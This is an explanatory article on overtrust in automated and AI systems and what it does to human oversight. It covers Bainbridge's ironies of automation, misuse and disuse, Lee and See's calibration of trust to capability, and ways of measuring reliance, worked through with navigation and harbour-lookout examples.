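# Overtrust in automated systems: when trust exceeds capability, and what this does to human oversight

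## Automation, trust and the human who is supposed to check

Overtrust in automation is trust in an automated system that goes beyond what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, first studied it with operators of aircraft, chemical plants and power stations in mind. It now also occurs among people who use artificial intelligence (AI). Overtrust matters because many dangerous machines have a person whose job is to notice when the machine goes wrong. Someone who trusts the machine too much may stop looking, or may see evidence of a fault and carry on. Trusting a good machine too little is also a mistake and causes its own problems, and researchers have mostly studied the two errors together.

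### What automation takes over

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This broad definition covers an autopilot, a hospital alarm and a program that ranks job applicants. It also covers AI systems, since it doesn't depend on how the machine arrives at its output.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work a machine can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. A car's satellite navigation device does the first three. It picks up satellite signals and traffic reports, works out where the car is and how long each road would take, and selects a route. The driver carries out the decision by turning the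 wheel, unless the car steers itself. Each kind of work can be automated to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a device that lists five routes leaves more of the choice to the driver than one that displays a single arrow.

The split is useful because, as Parasuraman and colleagues stress, automation changes what people do rather than simply removing some of their work. The driver with the device no longer plans a route, but now has to judge whether a ready-made route makes sense, which drivers with paper maps did not have to do.

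### Why a person stays in charge

One reason to keep a human supervisor, even when the machine usually does better, is that designers cannot automate everything. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) recorded the belief at the time that for most complex processes a human supervisor was far better than any computer in non-routine circumstances. Part of the explanation was that nobody could write equations for such circumstances, or even state exactly what would count as a good result. Computers now handle many cases they could not handle in 1984, but the second reason still applies wherever people cannot say in advance what they want.

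The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, also gave economic and political reasons why people would always have a substantial part in automated systems. Automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, and the public may refuse a high-risk system with no human in it. The European Union has since written a duty of human oversight into Article 14 of its AI Act. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats whether people can perform that duty as a separate question from whether the law requires them to.

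Sheridan and Hennessy call the person's role "supervisory control", by analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Similarly, a human supervisor plans what a machine should do, instructs it, monitors how it carries out the instructions, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better in the next cycle. The simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. In a nuclear power station, the emergency systems start by themselves in extreme conditions, and the supervisor takes the follow-up actions and manages the less threatening failures.

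A manager who knows the staff's work only through summaries depends on those summaries. The supervisor of a complex machine is in a similar position, seeing the process and acting on it through a computer. The supervisor cannot be aware of everything that is going on and has to take some of it on trust.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and contains no experiment, yet it remains the usual starting point for writing about human oversight of machines. Bainbridge criticized designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove the operator from the system. Bainbridge pointed out that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Worse, these designers still leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and in practice they are watching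 the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and that skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can change a temperature smoothly with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, who can set the whole process swinging on taking over and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. By then something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled than average.

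Knowledge fades in the same way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. Supervisors also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

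Bainbridge thought watching was close to hopeless, even though it looks like the easier task. The paper cites vigilance studies from around 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms have stopped working. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the readings stay normal and the trend becomes visible only when it is too late to control it.

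Another difficulty is that operators must check decisions the computer was installed to make better than they can. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to tell which ones are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Even where checking is possible, it takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance got worse with a computer aid because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The computer is therefore useful only if operators are willing to leave some of its decisions unchecked.

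The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get little practice on the job.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's criticism to her own profession. Human factors specialists tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to control through training, procedures, design and more automation, although few of those measures would work without people who adapt as they go. This seems a fair extension of Bainbridge's original point that the operator whom the designer wanted to remove fills the gaps in the design.

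Recent writers apply Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence of fading skills and reduced vigilance among regular users of AI. It also describes users who never acquire a skill because the agent was always there, a case that fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Even an experienced programmer may use an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language, and so supervise work that he or she could not have done alone. Control room operators might have nothing to do for hours, but someone working with an agent is often busy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgement.

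### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the ways people respond to the position Bainbridge described. *Use* is choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting it, or using it less than its performance deserves. They also defined *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on the people around it. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the machine, much as Bainbridge had complained, and both misuse and disuse become more likely.

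Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to neglect of the base rate, which is how often the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults while sounding by mistake in only 1 per cent of fault-free hours. Over 10,000 hours it will sound about once for a real fault and about a hundred times when there is no fault. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably also ignore it when the fault is real.

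People also reject machines for reasons other than bad performance. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much the operators valued their skill.

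The terms misuse and disuse describe behaviour without explaining it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes three causes. An operator may not recognise that both a manual and an automated option exist, may misjudge how well each would perform, or may knowingly choose the one with the worse expected outcome. Overtrust is a form of misjudgement, but the other two causes can produce misuse even when the operator's opinion of the machine is accurate.

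### How trust came into it

The idea that trust might explain such choices came from the study of human relationships. From the mid-1970s, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. By the 1984 workshop, the argument included the practical claim that an operator who does not trust the lower levels of a system will spend much extra time checking them and, beyond some point, will prefer to do the job by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that this behaviour depends on how trustworthy the operator perceives the system to be, regardless of how trustworthy it is. They expected novices to be wary of a new system, but they also cited a 1982 study in which relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better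 and faster themselves.

The psychologist Bonnie Muir based her theory of trust in machines on the work of the sociologist Bernard Barber, who had described trust between people as a set of expectations, including that others will perform their roles competently and honour their obligations. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) summarises Muir's version. A user expects technical competence (the machine does what its makers built it to do), persistence (it will behave tomorrow as it did today) and fiduciary responsibility. A machine has no obligations, so in practice fiduciary responsibility means that the user counts on the machine to look after its own function and so gives that function less attention. Muir and Neville Moray then tested the theory in a simulated process plant. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that operators' ratings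 of trust rested mainly on how competent they perceived the automation to be.

Researchers still disagree about whether trust in a machine is fundamentally the same as trust in a person or only resembles it. They have also used the word "trust" for both trust and trustworthiness. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) revisits his early list of seven attributes of trust and finds that five of them, such as reliability and robustness, are properties of the machine, while familiarity and dependence belong to the user. He writes that trustworthiness and trust are often confused, and without the distinction one could not say that somebody trusts a machine too much.

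### Four words for four things

Overtrust, misuse, complacency and automation bias are so similar that writers often use the terms interchangeably. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines automation bias as a tendency to "over-trust" automated systems, and Sheridan describes an overtrusting person as too complacent. The example of a driver using a navigation device shows how the terms differ. Accidents involving these devices are common enough to have a nickname, which Lin, Kuehl and colleagues used in the title of *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017). Some happen because the device treats a ferry crossing as a road, according to Borchers in *Zahlen, bitte! 52 “Deaths caused by GPS”*.

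A driver is following a navigation device towards a ferry crossing at night. The device has been right for years in the driver's home city, and the driver assumes it is just as good out here. This attitude is overtrust, and the driver had it before starting the engine. Following the arrow down a lane where the map is not good enough to follow is misuse, or overreliance, which a passenger could observe. Along the way the driver has stopped comparing the screen with the road and misses the moment when they begin to differ. This failure of monitoring is complacency. The driver then reads a sign for the ferry, sees the arrow still pointing straight ahead, and follows the arrow. This is automation bias, a failure in weighing information in which the machine's output replaces the driver's own judgement of the evidence.

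Bainbridge's point about lost practice fits the driver too, who would need landmarks to catch the error. The University of Exeter's *How GPS helps older drivers stay on the roads* reports that more frequent GPS use was associated with less reliance on landmarks. This is only a correlation, and people who were never good with landmarks may use GPS more.

The four often occur together, and Drnec and colleagues list complacency and automation bias as two related causes of misuse. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), try to explain both within one model. But each can occur without overtrust. A driver who thinks poorly of the device may follow it anyway because he is tired and late, and another may miss a wrong turn because a child is screaming in the back. Drnec and colleagues cite laboratory participants who reported high trust in a machine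 and then chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but still relied on a poor machine, particularly when they had a lot to do.

Sometimes the machine works correctly and the user makes the error. Borchers describes a couple on their way to Denmark who meant to enter the ferry port of Puttgarden, on the island of Fehmarn, but mistyped it. Their navigation device took them where they had told it to, which was Puttgarten, on the island of Rügen. In Sheridan's terms, they made a mistake at the instructing stage and then missed it at the monitoring stage.

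Confusing these terms causes problems when someone has to explain an accident. An investigator can usually establish that a person failed to check. If the investigator infers from this that the person trusted the machine too much, and then uses that excessive trust to explain the failure to check, the explanation is circular. It may also lead to the wrong remedy. A lecture on the device's limits might help a driver who believed in it too much, but it will do very little for one who was distracted by a screaming child.

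## Lee and See's definition: trust measured against capability

To avoid that circular reasoning, an investigator needs evidence of trust other than the failure to check. Lee and See's definition at least allows for such evidence. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capability, so the definition doesn't depend on how the person behaves.

### An attitude between belief and behaviour

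Before 2004, researchers used the word "trust" for different things. Some meant an expectation that someone will do a job competently or keep a promise, some meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some meant the vulnerable position of a person who has already handed over a job. Lee and See separated these meanings using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which information and experience produce beliefs, beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. In their definition, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person.

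A hypothetical harbour lookout works with a camera system that identifies approaching vessels. The lookout believes that the system has named almost every ship correctly this month. Trust is the lookout's readiness to count on the system. The intention is to log its answers tonight without picking up the binoculars, and reliance is doing so. The lookout may intend to rely on the system but not do it, because a supervisor insists on a visual check or the system takes too long to start. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but don't have time to engage it. If trust simply meant reliance, nobody could separate its effects from those of workload or self-confidence.

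Because the definition requires uncertainty and vulnerability, a person with nothing at stake has no need to trust anything. This is a problem for laboratory research. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 experiments and suspected that some of the tasks, such as classifying plants and animals, involved too little risk to require much trust. Only two of the papers dealt with medicine.

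### The diagonal

Lee and See's best-known figure plots capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. They call trust calibrated when it matches capability, as it does along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

The same level of trust can therefore be overtrust in one machine and distrust in a better one. It can also become overtrust without any change in the person's attitude, for instance if a software update makes the machine worse. A trusting disposition is also different from overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which some participants' questionnaire answers marked them as prone to complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, these participants detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while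 the others detected only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

Calibration is how close trust is to the diagonal, while resolution is how much trust changes when capability does. Suppose the harbour tries several camera systems that are right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, but the lookout's trust in them ranges only from 73 to 78. This poor resolution appears on the figure as a line much flatter than the diagonal, with the lookout overtrusting the worst system and distrusting the best. Some experiments in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey found this pattern, although people generally rated the more reliable systems as more trustworthy.

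Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, the lookout might trust the system to detect a vessel but not to identify it. With low functional specificity, the lookout has one level of trust for the whole system. People can also extend their trust or suspicion to other systems. In one experiment in the survey, a single inaccurate system led participants to check similar but independent systems more often. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including when outside conditions change it. With low temporal specificity, it responds only to long-term changes.

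### An aid in fog

Suppose the camera system names vessels correctly 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent of the time in fog, and one case in five occurs in fog. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent. The lookout thinks it is right 85 per cent of the time, whatever the weather. The lookout's trust is almost perfectly calibrated to the overall figure, but it is 5 points below the system's capability in clear weather and 25 points above it in fog.

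Now suppose that the lookout alone, with the help of ships' horns and radio traffic, is right 75 per cent of the time in fog, 15 percentage points more than the system. Over 1,000 cases, of which 200 are foggy, the system gets 120 of the foggy ones right and the lookout would get 150. The best policy is to use the system in clear weather and one's own judgement in fog, which gives 870 right answers, compared with 840 from always following the system. If the lookout is also right 75 per cent of the time in clear weather, giving up on the system altogether after seeing a few of its mistakes in fog would give only 750.

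Whether overtrust leads to a worse decision depends on what else the person could do. If the lookout alone were right only half the time in fog, following the system would be the better choice, even though trust would still exceed capability by 25 points. Overtrust might still matter in other ways, since someone who expects the system to be right 85 per cent of the time has less reason to ask for a second opinion or tell ships to slow down.

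In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a machine's errors were random, a person would get the most right answers by always following either the machine or their own judgment, whichever was right more often. Judging case by case helps only when the person can see a sign that the machine is likely to be wrong, such as fog in the lookout's case.

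### Capability that changes from question to question

Users of current AI models often have no such sign to go by. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right all sixteen times if it tried each variant in a family four times. By this standard the best five averaged 86 per cent.

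The use determines which number measures the model's capability. The first matters to somebody who asks one question once, but a company that runs the same check on thousands of documents with nobody watching should care more about the second. A user who expects 97 per cent is well calibrated for the single question but overtrusts the model by 11 points if the job requires consistency.

Capability also varied with the type of task. By the strict standard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 83 per cent of the mathematical and algorithmic families but 62 per cent of the visual ones, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen passed 93 and 48 per cent respectively. The human volunteers did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and verbal ones. A user who assumes that a model capable of difficult maths can also do a simple visual task, such as counting mugs, will therefore have the highest expectations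 of the model on visual tasks, where it is weakest.

Even separate levels of trust for sums and pictures may be too coarse. When one of the best twelve models failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. So a user who has just seen a model answer three nearly identical questions correctly has little warning about the fourth. Ordinary users would meet such failures less often than this test did, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

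### What "exceeds" could mean

In the harbour example, the lookout's trust was a percentage, which made the subtraction easy. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and its scores don't share a scale with reliability rates.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how hard it is to compare trust with capability. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system, and afterwards rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7. In the group that received plain advice, the average was 4.45. The system was right about 86 per cent of reviews in general, but the researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The average rating can't be compared directly with either percentage, because someone who ticks the middle of an agreement scale isn't saying that the system is right half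 the time. Converting the scale so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100 would turn 4.45 into 57.5, which would be overtrust compared with 50 per cent and distrust compared with 86, but that conversion would be arbitrary.

The questionnaires also have problems. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), researchers often write their own items without testing their validity, which makes the results hard to compare. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most commonly used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems at work. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single scale. Distrust here means a suspicion that a person may feel alongside trust, whereas Lee and See used the word for trust that falls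 short of a system's capability. If the finding is right, a figure whose only vertical axis is trust leaves out this suspicion.

Because trust and capability have no common scale, most researchers in the field compare systems instead. Wischnewski and colleagues found that the usual test of calibration is whether people rate a reliable system as more trustworthy than an unreliable one. They object that people might pass this test and still overestimate both systems. In Lee and See's terms, such a comparison can indicate resolution but not which side of the diagonal a person is on. Correlating trust with reliability has the same weakness, since trust can rise and fall with capability and still be too high throughout.

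A more direct solution is to ask users how many of the next 100 vessels they think the machine will name correctly. The answer is in the same unit as the machine's record, so one can literally exceed the other. The researcher has to ask about clear weather and fog separately, or a single answer of 85 will hide the error again. A harder problem is that the answer expresses a belief, and Lee and See placed trust one step after belief. A lookout may put the system at 60 per cent and still feel quite comfortable leaving it in charge. A percentage also treats all mistakes alike, although confusing a tug with a trawler matters less than missing a tanker. An estimate of reliability is therefore not quite trust, but it is the clearest way to make the definition testable.

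Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on numerical scales with a true zero. In their planned experiment, which has no results yet, a player and an automated partner called Otto sort puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt. Otto can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time. The player decides how much of the work to give it, and reports their trust each time the game stops, which is every 20 pieces. These scales would allow direct comparisons, but the numbers should not always match. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather, a lookout who is right 75 per cent of the time and cannot spot its mistakes should leave all of the vessels to it, rather than 90 per cent of them.

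### Do trust ratings predict behaviour?

Even a perfect measure of trust would be of limited use if trust were only weakly related to how people act. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average "quite low", so people who trust automation more don't necessarily depend on it more.

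A recent military experiment had a similar result. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators did several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Questionnaires measured their general tendency to trust technology and their trust in this particular automation, but neither measure predicted how much they used it. They did hand over the more dynamic tasks more often, and busier aviators more often followed prompts to switch the automation on. With only 17 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust.

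*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who rated their own reliance on an AI system higher were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation between people. That is not negligible, but participants were rating their reliance, which is presumably closer to their behaviour than trust is.

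This is consistent with Lee and See, who wrote that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. The correlation between trust and reliance across people can also be low even if each person relies more on a machine whenever their own trust in it rises. But a low correlation is another reason not to infer overtrust from misuse alone.

### Measuring what people do

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing behaviour, and not substituting one for the other. One way to measure reliance is to compare people's behaviour with the ideal amount of reliance. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate the images to an automated aid. From the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, the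 researchers could calculate that delegating 18 images was too many and delegating 10 was too few. They called these overtrust and undertrust, but Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a participant might simply have wanted less work.

Schemmer and colleagues developed a finer measure. The person first answers alone, then sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. The researchers leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgment. From the rest they calculate two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100 per cent.

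Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, giving a first answer to each before seeing advice. The first answer and the advice are both right in 50 decisions and both wrong in 10. Only the advice is right in 25, and only the first answer is right in the other 15. The table compares three people who have the same first answers and advice but treat the advice differently. All three keep their first answer when the advice agrees with it.

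| | Switches to right advice (of 25) | Keeps right answer (of 15) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the advice | 20 | 6 | 80% | 40% | 76 |
| Always follows it | 25 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 75 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 15 | 0% | 100% | 65 |

The first two people have almost the same final accuracy, but the ratios show that one resists some wrong advice and the other resists none. Schemmer and colleagues also propose calling reliance appropriate when the person with advice does better than either the person or the machine alone. The first person meets this criterion, with 76 right answers against 65 and 75, despite giving up a right answer in 9 cases out of 15. So a person can meet it and still be quite poor at catching the machine's errors. When catching those errors is the person's job, the second ratio is worth checking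 separately.

In the hotel review experiment, which had 200 participants, people who received plain advice switched to it in only 30 per cent of the cases where they should have, and kept their own right answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong. Their bigger problem was relying on the advice too little. When the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, the first figure rose to 39 per cent and the second stayed about the same, at 69 per cent. Average trust ratings hardly differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40), so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change.

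In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only 40 per cent of the time, or 38 per cent when the advice came with an explanation. These figures are not directly comparable with Schemmer and colleagues' second ratio, because that ratio leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway, while the 2026 study sorted cases only by whether the advice was correct.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that they counted overreliance in three different ways. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten used an older one, in which every final answer that matches wrong advice is overreliance, even if the person had the same answer before seeing the advice. By that count, the person in the table who never follows the advice still overrelies 10 times. The remaining two experiments looked at how far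 the machine's influence helps or harms the person. They would label correcting a mistake by following good advice "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two approaches would call it appropriate.

These measures are also difficult to apply to human oversight. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice. The two ratios require this step, but it also forces people to look at every case. A supervisor who has stopped looking never forms a first answer, so the method cannot detect that failure.

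### What counts as overreliance

Definitions of overreliance vary in a similar way, sometimes within one paper. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define it as relying on language models beyond their capabilities. They also give a common definition from earlier work, adopting a wrong output or delegating when one shouldn't. For a count of AI accidents and failures, they use a third criterion. They had three language models search 1,339 reported incidents for those in which people relied on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation.

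The harbour lookout example shows why the choice of definition matters. One foggy night, the lookout logs the system's answer without checking it, and the answer happens to be right. The lookout has relied on the system beyond its capability and without verification, but has not adopted a wrong output. The next day is clear, and the lookout accepts one of the system's rare mistakes. This time the lookout has adopted a wrong output, although leaving the job to a system that is right 90 per cent of the time was sensible. Whether the lookout checked adequately depends on what the harbour could reasonably expect.

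Ibrahim and colleagues also describe overreliance as behaviour that results from excessive trust, though they note that people rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload. The 2025 report by Ranes and colleagues goes further, using "complacency" as another name for too much trust. Either wording makes the circular explanation of accidents part of the definition.

All of these definitions are hard to apply to some uses of AI. Language models give answers that are partly right, and people ask them about careers and relationships, where there may be no agreed right answer. Without one, a researcher can't say how capable the model is, and so can't tell whether anyone's trust exceeds its capability.

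## How trust comes to exceed capability

Trust can exceed capability when a person's trust rises past what the machine can do, or when the machine gets worse and the person's trust stays the same. Lee and See's model of how trust changes over time covers both cases.

### The loop

In that model, belief leads to trust, then intention, then reliance, and reliance produces new information that feeds back into belief. After the harbour lookout has left a night's vessels to the camera system, whatever he or she sees of the results will affect the lookout's trust in it the next night.

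The lookout learns about the system by watching it work, reading its display and listening to colleagues. How much trust the lookout forms from this also depends on a general disposition to trust, the harbour's organisation and the surrounding culture. In deciding whether to use the system tonight, the lookout weighs that trust against workload, the risk of a mistake, the effort of switching it on, and confidence in his or her own eyes. Somebody may also have configured the system wrongly, and fog or poor maintenance can reduce its capability without the lookout finding out.

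Trust and use can reinforce each other, so that a small difference in trust grows into a large one. Suppose two lookouts start the same job, one slightly more trusting of the automated system than the other. The more trusting lookout switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it more. The other keeps using binoculars and never sees the system work, so has no reason to trust it more. After a month they may have quite different opinions of the same system. Lee and See suggest that this may be why experimenters find such large individual differences in trust, and why people tend to settle into either fully automatic or fully manual control.

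### What people base their trust on

Trust has three bases in this model. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The lookout might trust the camera system because it has named most ships correctly so far, because comparing outlines with a register of vessels seems a sensible method, or because the makers designed it for harbours.

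People who don't know how well a system performs infer it from what they do know, such as its purpose, and the inference can be wrong. A lookout who knows only that a system is meant to identify ships may assume that it identifies them well, even in fog. Lee and See cite a study in which people thought that a television set showing only news had better content than one showing all kinds of programmes.

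Bonnie Muir had expected trust in machines to develop as trust between people often does, based first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. But in her experiments with Neville Moray, faith mattered early, and operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith. Lee and See conclude that there is no fixed order. People use the information they have, and on the first day they usually have a description of the machine but no record of its performance. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments behind it now look less reliable. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's work and found patterns of data inconsistent with theirs. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

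The basis of trust may also affect how easily it changes. Between people, trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on their record. If the same is true of machines, a lookout who trusts the camera system because of who made it may keep trusting it through failures that would shake the trust of a colleague who judges it only by its record.

### Calculating, comparing and feeling

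Lee and See also distinguish three ways in which people turn such information into trust. In the *analytic* way, a person reasons about the machine, for instance by estimating how often it will fail and what each failure would cost. This takes effort, and experts seldom do it consciously. In the *analogical* way, the person puts the machine into a familiar category, or follows a rule or a reputation. A lookout might reason that the new system is probably good because its maker also built the harbour's excellent radar. In the *affective* way, the person feels more comfortable with the machine when it does what they expected, and less comfortable when it doesn't.

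"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" argues that feelings influence reasoning about a machine more than reasoning influences feelings. Part of its evidence is a gambling experiment in which healthy participants showed a bodily stress response, and began to avoid the risky choices, before they could say which choices were risky. The experiment did not involve automation, so applying its result to trust in machines is a hypothesis. If it is correct, it would help explain why people's trust in a machine can differ from their beliefs about it.

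What people hear about a system can outweigh their own experience of it. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to warnings. But in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect.

### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known measurements of trust changing over time come from John Lee's doctoral research under Neville Moray, which the two published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment. Each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump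 failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped a lot after each fault.

A fault affected operators' trust for several trials. If the fault was temporary, trust recovered gradually afterward. If it persisted, trust declined until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. These operators did not extend their distrust of the faulty controller to similar controllers that worked independently of it, so their trust showed fairly good functional specificity.

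Whether operators used the automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. Those who had little trust in the controller and high confidence in themselves tended to take over, and those with the opposite attitudes tended to leave it on. Lee and See report a similar pattern in a study of drivers using a navigation aid. Its errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system modelled on their own behaviour, which performed exactly as well as they did.

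Lee and See write that the equation from this research accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in reliance. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, gives the figures as 60.9 to 86.5 per cent for trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together, not for trust alone. The equation also included the operator's earlier reliance on the controller, so part of the variance it explained may reflect habit. The high figures are therefore compatible with the low correlation between trust and dependence that Patton and Wickens found across people.

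### How long trust lags behind

The 1992 results suggested that trust follows a first-order differential equation. In the experiment, faults and the plant's output drove the changes in trust. If a single number, capability, stands for both, the equation is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is capability and τ is the time constant, which determines how quickly trust adjusts. The further trust is from capability, the faster it changes. After one time constant about 37 per cent of the original gap remains, and after two about 14 per cent.

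In an invented example, a system's capability drops suddenly from 0.95 to 0.60. Trust was at 0.95 before the drop and adjusts with a time constant of 10 trials, so trust after t trials is 0.60 + 0.35 × e^(−t/10). It is still about 0.73 after 10 trials and 0.65 after 20, and takes about 36 trials to come within 0.01 of capability. The operator overtrusts the system throughout, despite having no bias in its favour and seeing about four failures in the first 10 trials. If the system had improved suddenly, the same lag would have produced distrust.

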